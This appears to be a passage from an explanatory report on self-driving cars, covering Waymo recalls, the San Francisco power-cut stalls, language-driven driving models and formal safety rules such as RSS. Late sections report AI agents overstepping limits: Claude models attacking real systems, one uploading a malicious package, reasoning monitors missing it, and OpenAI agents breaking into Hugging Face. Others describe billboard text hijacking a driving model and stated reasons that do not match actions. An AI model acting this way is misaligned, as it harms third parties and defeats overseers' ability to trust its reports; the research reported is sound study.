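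A simple invented planner shows why the car's behaviour does not reveal which fault it had. Let p be the estimated probability that a lane is closed, C the penalty for driving in a closed lane, and H the cost of staying near some other hazard. The car enters the lane if

p × C < H

Suppose H is 30:

| Software | p | C | p × C | Enters the lane? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the closure but ranks it too low | 0.95 | 20 | 19 | Yes |
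| Ranks closures properly but misses this one | 0.05 | 400 | 20 | Yes |
| Recognises the closure and ranks it properly | 0.95 | 400 | 380 | No |

Better recognition would not help the first car, which already recognises the closure. A higher penalty would do little for the second car unless it were extreme. At p = 0.05, the car would stay out only if the penalty exceeded 600, and a planner with such a penalty might avoid lanes that were very probably open.

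Elliot Slade, a Waymo passenger in May, recalled construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said that the car "sped up", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Police chased the car, which eventually left the highway. His account does not establish whether the car accelerated because its software took the closed lane for an empty one, or to get away from something else.

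Waymo can probably tell the two faults apart from its recordings. In May it restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes, and it lifted the restriction in June. The "and/or" could mean that some cars had one fault and some had the other. But Waymo left the cause field blank on this form too, even in the amended version it filed on 2 July.

The amended version does describe the remedy, which addresses both faults. The new software recognises construction zones better and ranks them higher relative to other freeway hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, which limits the danger if the first two changes fail. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs about 60 metres to stop from 65 mph but only about 18 metres from 35 mph.

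Waymo also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that enters such a zone. It changed its operations to identify planned closures better, which should make the cars less dependent on reading a sign at the ramp.

Waymo started installing the software on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and barred them until the company shows it has corrected the problem, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other cities.

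Waymo also filed a new recall, 26E086, for 4,488 vehicles. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo is working on the final remedy, and its cars are staying off freeways for now.

The June update did not solve the problem, but the counts cannot show whether it helped. Waymo's earlier report lists 13 cars over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and mentions other events without counting them. The new recall lists 11 incidents over 40 days, and one incident may involve several cars. Waymo also restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and has not published how far its cars drove on freeways in either period.

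### Instructions from the police

On 6 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. In a manoeuvre like this, the police signal drivers to stay behind by the way they drive, and there may be no cone or sign for the software to detect. In their statements, neither Waymo nor the regulator explained whether the software recognised the vehicles as police or detected that they were holding back traffic.

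A second recall, filed on the same day as 26E086, concerned officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The software had therefore detected and followed the order, but apparently stopped applying it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November.

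### The power cut: when every car asks for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's engineers had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

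In some cases, however, a car also asked remote assistance to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its service "out of an abundance of caution". The checks were reasonable, because a dead signal can look much like a working one that the cameras can't read. In May 2026, after a video appeared to show a Waymo car running a red light in Dallas, the company said the light had been "heavily dimmed", the Dallas Observer reported.

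Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the power cut to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. The company detected the first dark traffic signals at noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began to send remote staff far more requests for confirmation than usual. Waymo does not explain the timing, but the sun had just set, which may have made unlit signals harder to interpret. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

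A small rise in the number of requests can cause very long waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 cars each reach a dark signal every six minutes, which makes 100 crossings a minute, and that remote staff can answer five requests a minute. If cars ask at 3% of crossings, staff receive three requests a minute and can keep up. If cars ask at 8%, staff receive eight and the queue grows by three a minute. After half an hour, 90 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 90 / 5 = 18 minutes. (The real queue would grow a little more slowly, because a waiting car does not reach any more signals.)

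For one car on an ordinary day, requesting help from remote staff is a good choice, because a short wait does little harm and a wrong decision at an intersection could kill someone. But the wait gets longer as more cars request help, and each stopped car also delays the traffic behind it. Human drivers at a dark traffic light decide individually, so some hesitate while others go, but Waymo's cars share their software and remote staff, so one event can make hundreds of them send the same request within minutes.

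Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis that night. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

By Waymo's account, the cars in San Francisco did what their developers had told them to do when they waited for an answer. The problem was that the answers came late. In Austin three weeks later, a remote worker's wrong answer led a car to pass a school bus.

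### How many cars stalled, and whom they delayed

Waymo had 829 cars operating in the affected area for at least part of the time between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. The car continued by itself after more than 96% of these stops. People had to retrieve it after the rest, which happened at least 63 times according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

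SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stops, since no more than 829 cars were there. Not every stop happened at a dark signal, because Waymo includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. Waymo also says it is not always certain that a car needed the help it received. The number of cars that stalled at dark signals is therefore not public.

The effect on emergency services is better documented. In SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city lists three incidents from its fire department's dispatch records:

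| Dispatched | Emergency | What the Waymo car did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:18 pm | The substation fire | Blocked traffic, so firefighters had to move it to make room for other crews |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance call | Delayed the ambulance by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | A fire near Grant Avenue | Blocked an additional fire crew on its way |

The first incident happened more than two and a half hours before the surge that Waymo describes, so the backlog of requests does not explain it. The backlog helps explain why the city later had trouble getting cars moved. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had also slowed answers on the hotline.

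The city identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because the suspension stopped new rides but did not move cars that were already stuck.

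SFMTA thinks these figures miss many incidents because staff put the emergency ahead of record-keeping. It also acknowledges that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut. Emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and most had nothing to do with automated vehicles. Waymo told the commission in January that its stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). That fairly describes the three incidents on record, though a 40-minute wait for an ambulance can be fatal.

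### Telling the cars about the power cut

Waymo can now mark an area as having lost power. Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, said that cars given this information don't need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The cameras may record the same image as before, but a signal that looks dead in an area without power very probably is dead. Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

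The fix removes most of the requests when they would otherwise arrive all at once, but it also removes a check. If one signal in the marked area still has power but is dim or partly hidden, a car that no longer sends a request might treat a red light as a stop sign. Waymo has not described how its software guards against this.

The information also would not help much in an emergency that raises other questions, such as an earthquake that damages roads. Waymo could hire enough remote staff for a larger surge, but at the March hearing it declined to disclose how many it has per car, so the city cannot judge how large a surge they could handle. More staff would not help if the cars could not reach them. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the December power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Without a connection, a car that must wait for an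 answer may be stuck until someone comes to move it. San Francisco has asked California's regulators to require companies to scale their emergency plans with fleet size and test them with the city before the next disaster.

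## Language models given driving orders in words

A Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a remote worker answered "No" to a narrow question from the software. Some newer driving models accept open-ended orders, such as "turn left here" or "stay behind the truck". With such a model, the passenger in the airport story could influence how the car drives as well as where it goes.

Researchers call these systems vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a language model that takes in text and camera images and produces text and a planned path.

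### From words to a planned path

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. A VLA also converts patches of camera images into lists of numbers. It combines the passenger's words, the images and the car's recent motion into one sequence, then calculates a likely continuation that includes a path.

The chipmaker NVIDIA describes one such system in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). It plans in three steps:

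1. The model receives images from two front cameras, the car's motion over the previous two seconds and, optionally, text such as a passenger's command. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
2. It writes a short reason for what it is about to do, for example that it will slow down to yield to a pedestrian.
3. A second, smaller network starts with random numbers and adjusts them in a few steps until they describe a path. The result is an acceleration and a curvature for each of the next 64 tenths of a second, from which the software calculates where the car should be.

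On a powerful workstation chip this takes 99 milliseconds, and writing the reason takes 70 of them. In terms of probabilities, the model works like this:

p(reason, path | images, motion, order) = p(reason | images, motion, order) × p(path | images, motion, order, reason)

The order can affect the path directly or through the reason. But the formula does not require either effect to be large, so the path may depend almost entirely on the images.

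The main difference between orders in words and other ways of telling a car what to do is that an order in words reaches an already trained network as one more input. It changes the car's path only to the extent that training has made the path depend on it. A programmed rule, by contrast, can tie the word "stop" to the brakes, and anyone who can read the code can check that it does. A reward function shapes the network during training and is usually absent on the road. Recorded driving may not teach the network to rely much on words, because the network can predict the path well without them if the images and the car's motion already show what the human driver was about to do.

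NVIDIA first trained Alpamayo-R1 by imitation, using recorded driving and then 700,000 video segments with written reasons for the driver's action. Other AI models wrote most of those reasons. NVIDIA then trained some versions with reinforcement learning. A version that wrote reasons left the road in 11% of 75 difficult simulated scenarios, compared with 17% for a version that only planned paths. It had close encounters with other road users in 3% of scenarios, compared with 4%, a difference well within the margin of error.

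### The same road with opposite requests

A car that turns left when its passenger says "turn left" might have turned left anyway. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) listed faithful measurement of instruction following among the field's unsolved problems. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that uses pairs of runs. Both runs start in the same place with the same traffic and random seed, but the passenger asks the car to turn left in one and to go straight in the other. Both requests are safe and feasible, and a program given the targets had completed both. A car that always turns left would carry out half the requests but complete no pairs.

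The researchers ran six models in the CARLA simulator on 64 pairs, with three wordings of each request:

| Model | Requests carried out (of 384) | Pairs completed (of 192) | Requests that met looser criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 47 | 0 | 29% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31 | 2 | 42% |
| SimLingo | 30 | 2 | 49% |
| Qwen-Drive | 7 | 0 | 16% |
| OneVL | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Impromptu-VLA | 1 | 0 | 20% |

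The six models carried out 118 of 2,304 requests. In 110 of those cases (93.2%), the same model failed at the opposite request.

The criteria were strict, so a car told to park in space B204 had to stop inside the lines, at a valid angle, and stay there. Under looser criteria, SimLingo completed 36% of pairs and Alpamayo 1.5 completed 31%, so the words probably have more influence than the strict figures suggest. But a car can meet the looser criteria without doing everything the passenger asked. Four of the six models were also trained mainly on recordings of real roads, so they may have performed worse with CARLA's computer-generated images.

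Unfamiliar images are less likely to explain the failures in the second part of the test, which used three-dimensional reconstructions of real streets. Eight models attempted 30 pairs each, and only one of the 240 attempts succeeded. In that attempt, SimLingo drove at 3 to 7 km/h in one run and at 8 to 12 km/h in the other, as requested. Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, never collided or left the road, but it drove almost identically whatever the passenger had asked for. Its two runs in a pair were typically 15 centimetres apart, and when the requests concerned speed, their speeds typically differed by 0.2 km/h. Most runs gave the car only about five seconds to respond, but that was long enough for the program that knew the targets to meet them.

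Results were similar on recorded drives, where the model only plans a path. For 441 pairs of requests based on Waymo recordings, the two reference paths were on average 4 metres apart, while the paths that four models planned were only 0.2 to 0.4 metres apart. A change can be measurable but much too small to carry out the request, which helps explain why *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) could report that passengers' instructions measurably changed the paths of a planner called OpenEMMA.

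Results also varied with the wording of the request. SimLingo turned left safely when the request was "Turn left at this intersection", but failed the safety criteria when it was "Take the left turn at the junction" or "At this intersection, go left". No model completed both halves of a pair in all three wordings. Each request ran with only one random seed, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

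Orders with several parts were harder still. The models failed in all 504 attempts to visit two places in order, use a particular parking space if another was occupied, or return to a place they had to remember.

### Unsafe requests

A car that ignores its passenger will also ignore a dangerous order, which can look like good judgement. Zihan You and colleagues gave the six models six requests that were unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. Two were to park in an occupied space. The others were to overtake immediately when it was unsafe, follow another car less than a second behind, drive at 50 km/h or more where the limit was lower, and cut in dangerously.

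The models took the prohibited action three times in 36 trials, twice with Alpamayo 1.5 and once with Impromptu-VLA. However, only seven trials met the test's safety criteria, and only three ended with the response the researchers wanted. All three were refusals, two by LMDrive and one by Qwen-Drive. No model gave the right response in the 24 trials that called for a safe fallback or a modified version of the request.

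Six requests are too few for a ranking. The study also did not include a harmless version of each request for comparison, so a "refusal" may only mean that the car did not respond to the words. The cars had no way to explain their behavior to a passenger.

Some designers have therefore added a separate decision about whether to obey. In *Jev with Foresight* (2026), a decision model first estimates the probability that a command explicitly asks the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law. The system then applies fixed thresholds:

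| Estimate | Response |
|---|---|
| Probability that the command is unsafe is 0.8 or more | Refuse |
| Probability that the command is unsafe is between 0.2 and 0.8 | Ask for clarification |
| Probability that the command is unrelated to driving is 0.5 or more | Ignore |
| None of these | Carry out |

The model also rates how aggressively the passenger wants the car to drive, on a scale from "stop" to "as fast as possible". The airport request would get the highest rating but would probably pass the first check, because the passenger does not explicitly ask for anything illegal. A second model then predicts the outcome of each possible manoeuvre. The decision model is instructed not to choose a manoeuvre that leads to a collision or danger if a safe one exists.

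This division of labour is sensible, since a passenger in a hurry wants a quick trip rather than a refusal. But the passenger's safety then depends on the predictions and on the decision model obeying an instruction of its own. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) instead trains the driving model itself to follow safe navigation instructions and to recognise those that conflict with the scene.

### When the reason and the path disagree

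VLAs write their reasons in plain English before they act, which would help investigators after a crash if the reasons were accurate. Investigators had to work out from recorded data why Uber's and Cruise's cars acted as they did.

NVIDIA checked how often the explanation was right by comparing each written reason with the planned path. Its software sorted both into simple actions, such as slowing down or steering left, and counted a match only if they agreed on both speed and steering. The *Alpamayo-R1* team tested a small version of the model after several kinds of training:

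| Training | Quality of reasons (out of 5) | Share of reasons that match the path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for good reasons and for matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus all of these and a reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When training rewarded only good reasons, the learner wrote better reasons but the car's actions matched them less well, because the score did not depend on how the car acted. Adding an explicit reward for matching fixed much of this. However, the final evaluation seems to use the same check that was used to assign the reward, so it may overstate the improvement.

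An independent test was less favourable. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recordings of real drives and selected the scenes in which a model wrote that it would move left or right. They then checked on which side its planned path ended:

| Model | Scenes in which the path ended on the stated side |
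|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) |

The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance. Alpamayo 1.5 had been trained with reinforcement learning, but the version of Alpamayo-R1 in this test had not. The test may be somewhat unfair to them, because if a car moves left around a parked van and then returns to its lane, its path may end where it would have ended anyway, or to the right if the road bends that way. But the researchers found individual cases in which the reason changed from moving right to moving left while the path stayed about the same.

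A model's stated reason may match its path without having produced it. Manalu and colleagues tested this by changing the text that a model had written, keeping the images the same, and having the model plan again. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, because any change of wording can shift the path slightly. When they replaced the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's text with a different one, the path moved by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth as much as when they blanked out the cameras. AutoVLA's path moved by 0.20 metres on one set of recordings when they changed the decision, and by 0.45 metres when they deleted the text. AutoVLA's text nearly always agrees with its path, but the path depends rather little on the text.

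*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a more extreme result for two models. The models planned nearly identical paths in the same scene whether researchers gave them reasons that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration, as long as the models had either the images or the car's past motion.

Training a model to write reasons can still improve its driving, as Alpamayo-R1's lower off-road rate suggests. The extra training may help the network detect what matters in a scene. But these experiments give reason to doubt that the text records why the car moved.

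A match between the model's stated reason and the car's path also doesn't show whether the car obeyed. In one *Language2Drive* run, the order was, "Do not overtake; remain behind the slow truck." Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it was completing a pass, and it did pass the truck. In another run, the passenger told the model to keep to its current lane. The model wrote that it was changing lanes but stayed in its lane. An investigator would need to compare the order, the stated reason and the car's movement.

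According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), most attempts to make language and action agree use training data and rewards, which encourage agreement but don't guarantee it. Developers who need a guarantee mainly use rule-based software outside the language model to limit what it may do.

### Words on a road sign

A VLA receives words from its cameras as well as from the passenger. The cameras record road signs, advertisements and lettering on vans, and all of this ends up in the same sequence of tokens as the passenger's order. Human drivers know that a "Road Closed" sign overrides the passenger and an advertisement does not, but a model has to learn this.

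*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives an example of each mistake, using edited photographs of real streets. In one, the user's order was to drive ahead, but the model followed a roadside billboard with an instruction to turn right. In the other, the order was the same, and the model chose to drive on despite a sign showing that the road was closed. The system made the right choice in both cases when it had an added step to judge whether each text was relevant and safe to act on.

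The two mistakes need opposite corrections. A model that ignored all text outside the car would not follow the billboard, but it would also miss the closure. One that obeyed all text would respond to the closure but also follow the billboard.

People could also exploit the first mistake. *CHAI* (2025), a study of such attacks, found that a driving language model called DriveLM treated words on a sign as an instruction to turn left, whether they were in Chinese, Spanish or a mixture of Spanish and English. The model's written explanation for the turn was that it was following the traffic signal. That explanation would look normal in a crash report, which is another reason to be wary of written explanations.

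In both studies, these models chose an action in response to a prompt and did not steer a car. The examples show that the mistake is possible, but not how often a car would make it in ordinary traffic.

### From research models to cars with passengers

All these results on orders, reasons and signs come from simulators, recorded drives and pictures, and none from a model car or a public road. NVIDIA drove a test car with Alpamayo-R1 on city streets and reports that it handled complex situations without human intervention. NVIDIA does not say how far the car drove or describe any orders from a passenger, so the drive shows that the model can run in a real car but shows little about whether it obeys.

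The latest version, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), is also not yet ready for use in a taxi. It has 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and needed about 72 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre chip. NVIDIA calls for additional testing before anyone deploys it, and suggests using it to train smaller models that fit in a car. Those models might follow orders better or worse than the original. Despite its size, Alpamayo 2 Super carried out 8 of 60 requests on the reconstructed streets of *Language2Drive*, more than any other model, and completed no pairs.

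The 93.2% is therefore not a failure rate for robotaxis. Passengers in today's driverless taxis choose a destination rather than individual manoeuvres, and companies can add maps, hand-written checks and remote staff that the research models lacked. The results do matter for a company that wants to let passengers direct the driving, because a good safety record would not be evidence that its cars follow orders. Alpamayo 1.5 drove safely on the reconstructed streets while almost completely ignoring the orders it was given.

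### Following instructions outside driving

General-purpose language models, which write software and carry out long tasks on computers, have sometimes shown nearly the opposite fault, pursuing a task further than the person who set it would want.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Their instructions also did not specify which systems they were allowed to attack. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

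The order was false and incomplete, which explains part of what happened, and a defender of the old saying could blame it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. When Anthropic reran parts of that case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The order explains less of what Mythos 5 did. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran the episode with stronger evidence, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These rates are hard to apply to real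 systems because the models that called the reconstruction a simulation were right.

Anthropic also tested new monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A safety check that relied on a driving model's written reasoning could fail in the same way.

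An OpenAI benchmark tests whether a model respects the limits of its instructions when a task is difficult or impossible. It is based on the July 2026 incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its limits in 48% of cases, and its successor GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but the developers already knew about the failure on which the test is modelled.

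## Attempts to define and measure safe driving

In many of the cases described so far, the instructions left something out or ranked two aims wrongly. The obvious remedy is to write better instructions, and since 2017 several developers have tried to define careful driving precisely enough for a computer to follow and an outsider to check. Their definitions can rule out some crashes, but only under assumptions about brakes, roads and other drivers that a car can't fully verify. Researchers therefore also count crashes, although counting them is not straightforward.

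### A formula for a safe gap

The best-known definition of safe driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presented it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

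They began by ruling out a promise never to crash. A car with others on all sides can't escape if one of them swerves into it, and the only sure way to avoid that position is to stay parked. They aimed for a car that never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. Its behaviour follows five rules, in paraphrase:

1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
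3. Don't insist on having right of way.
4. Take extra care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

To make the first rule exact, they calculated the gap a car needs in the worst case. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind happens to be accelerating, continues to do so until its software responds, and then brakes less hard than the car ahead. The calculation uses these quantities:

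- v is the speed of the car behind, and w the speed of the car ahead
- ρ is the response time of the car behind
- a is the most it accelerates during that time
- b is the least deceleration it then achieves
- B is the greatest deceleration of the car ahead

During the response time, the car behind covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + ρa. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed u needs a distance of u²/(2b) to stop, so the car behind travels another (v + ρa)²/(2b). The car ahead travels w²/(2B) before it stops. The gap must cover the difference:

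d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 3, 4 and 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

This is close to the 40 metres that the two-second rule for human drivers would give. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* compares the formula with that rule.

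The car doesn't have to keep this gap at all times, since another driver may cut in. When the gap becomes too small, the car must start braking within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this procedure never hits the car ahead if the assumptions hold. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the car to stop in time. The same argument applies each time this happens, so it covers the whole trip. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for movement along the lane with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof.

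The definition also doesn't depend on how the rest of the software works. A simple program can check a manoeuvre against the formula before the car carries it out, even if nobody can inspect why a learned planner proposed it.

### How the guarantee depends on its assumptions

If the developers assume that their car can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term falls from 57.8 to 38.5 and the gap shrinks from 43 to about 24 metres. The proof is valid for both values. But if a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², a car with a 24-metre gap will, in the worst case, hit the stopped car ahead at about 45 km/h, even though the software applied the formula correctly.

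The maximum braking of the car ahead is even harder to know. To be cautious, developers can assume a very high value for B, but with no limit on B, the required gap is the same as if the car ahead were already standing still. In the example with b = 4, the gap would grow to 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that traffic could not flow normally this way, and suggest that regulators set reasonable values, with different ones for rain, ice and snow. Their guarantee therefore depends partly on a political decision about how much risk to accept from cars that brake unusually hard.

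Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined these assumptions in more detail in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). They supported the approach, and Weast worked for Intel, Mobileye's parent company. They noted that a car brakes less well on a downhill slope, in a tight bend, or when its brakes are wet or overheated, and that the car ahead may have better tyres. On ice, with a and b at 1 m/s² and B at 2, the formula gives a gap of about 120 metres at the same speed. Keeping that gap all year would be safe but make the car of little use, while the dry-road gap would be dangerous in winter. *VLM-CASE* (2026) criticises values that developers fix in advance for the same reason.

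Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, each with its own strict limits, and proving safety within each set. The uncertainty is then whether the car has correctly recognised its conditions. This is an improvement, because the car can be careful when it's unsure, but the proof then depends on the car's perception.

They also found that the formula can require too little distance, because it compares where the two cars stop, and the cars might collide before then. Suppose the car behind has the better brakes, with b = 8 and B = 4, and both cars are again travelling at 20 metres per second. The formula gives a negative number, so the required distance is zero. But the car behind needs about 2.4 metres, because it keeps accelerating for half a second while the other car is already slowing down. The original proof assumed that the car behind brakes less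 hard than the one ahead, so Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation for the other case.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that no choice of values helps if the software doesn't detect the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat detection as a separate problem and propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. This helps with random misses, but it helps less if both systems have trouble with the same unusual sight, such as a person lying beside the car.

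Another objection is to the RSS rule that whoever departed from the prescribed response is responsible for a crash. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that this rule can be unfair to a driver whose departure helped other people on the road.

In *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Unwritten Rules of the Road*, Mobileye answers doubts by inviting outsiders to name a scenario that a car using RSS could not handle. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the five rules are incomplete, but it doesn't answer the objections about brakes, ice and detection, which concern familiar scenarios in which RSS is given wrong inputs.

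RSS is nevertheless widely used. *ScenePilot* (2026), a study that generates dangerous test scenarios, describes RSS as widely adopted but had to loosen its deliberately cautious distances. A Chinese industry standard uses it. Mobility Engineering Tech's *MOIA’s L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year* reports that Volkswagen's automated ID. Buzz van has a driving policy based on RSS and that Uber planned to use the van in Los Angeles from 2026.

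The engineering association IEEE published a broader standard, IEEE 2846, in 2022. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build safety models of this kind. IEEE explains on its working group's page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, that compliance does not guarantee overall safety and that the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction. Such errors played a part in the Uber, Cruise and Waymo cases.

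### Rulebooks: deciding which rule gives way

RSS deals with collisions, but a car has many other rules to follow, and sometimes it can't follow all of them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy used rulebooks, the ranked lists of rules that Abouelazm and colleagues recommend. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a possible trip would break it, with zero for full compliance. To compare two trips, the software finds the most important rule on which they differ and chooses the trip that breaks it less.

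Consider an invented example in which a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. Its rulebook has four rules, from most to least important:

| Option | Collision | Too close to the cyclist | Stuck behind the cyclist | Crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0.7 m | 0 | 0 |
| Wait behind | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross the line, road clear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
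| Cross the line, car coming | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the road is clear, the second rule eliminates squeezing past the cyclist and the third eliminates waiting, so the car crosses the solid line. If another car is coming, crossing would break the first rule, so the best remaining option is to wait. If the designers swapped the last two rules, the car would wait behind the cyclist for as long as the solid line lasted.

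Censi and colleagues tested a similar choice by having their planner pass a stationary vehicle. When they ranked clearance above lane keeping, the planner crossed the lane boundary and gave the vehicle enough room. When they reversed the order, it stayed in the lane and passed too close.

Anyone who writes a rule this way has to consider what should happen when the car must break it. A speed-limit rule that gives 0 below the limit and 1 above it scores a brief excess the same as a long one. A rule that measures how long and by how much the car exceeded the limit keeps the excess small even when something more important requires speeding.

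Ranking rules instead of adding up points also has a weakness, because the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs the largest breach of a lower one. In the cyclist example, a car might cross the line to gain one centimetre of clearance. Designers can limit this by setting a distance beyond which extra clearance no longer matters, as Censi and colleagues did in their clearance rule.

In one of their experiments, changing the order of the rules changed the planner's choice. The planner's input showed two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the oncoming lane, and the car could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, which gave it more distance to brake and a lower impact speed. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and crashed at a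 higher speed. Both plans followed their rulebooks, so somebody has to decide whether avoiding blame should come before reducing the impact. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not decide this alone. They want national or global rules for safety and liability, set after public debate, with the remaining priorities left to manufacturers.

In 2019, nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would require about 200, including one against frightening farm animals.

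### Why traffic law is not ready-made code

Much of traffic law is too vague to supply these rules, because it relies on words such as "reasonable" and "careful". Courts work out what those words mean case by case, often after a crash, but a programmer has to choose a number in advance.

Laws also conflict in ways that people resolve without much thought. If something suddenly appears in front of a car, Mobileye wants the car to swerve into the next lane when that lane is free, even if this breaks a rule about lane lines. A car that never crossed a lane line would hit the obstacle. Both the law and the customs that other drivers expect a car to know also vary from place to place.

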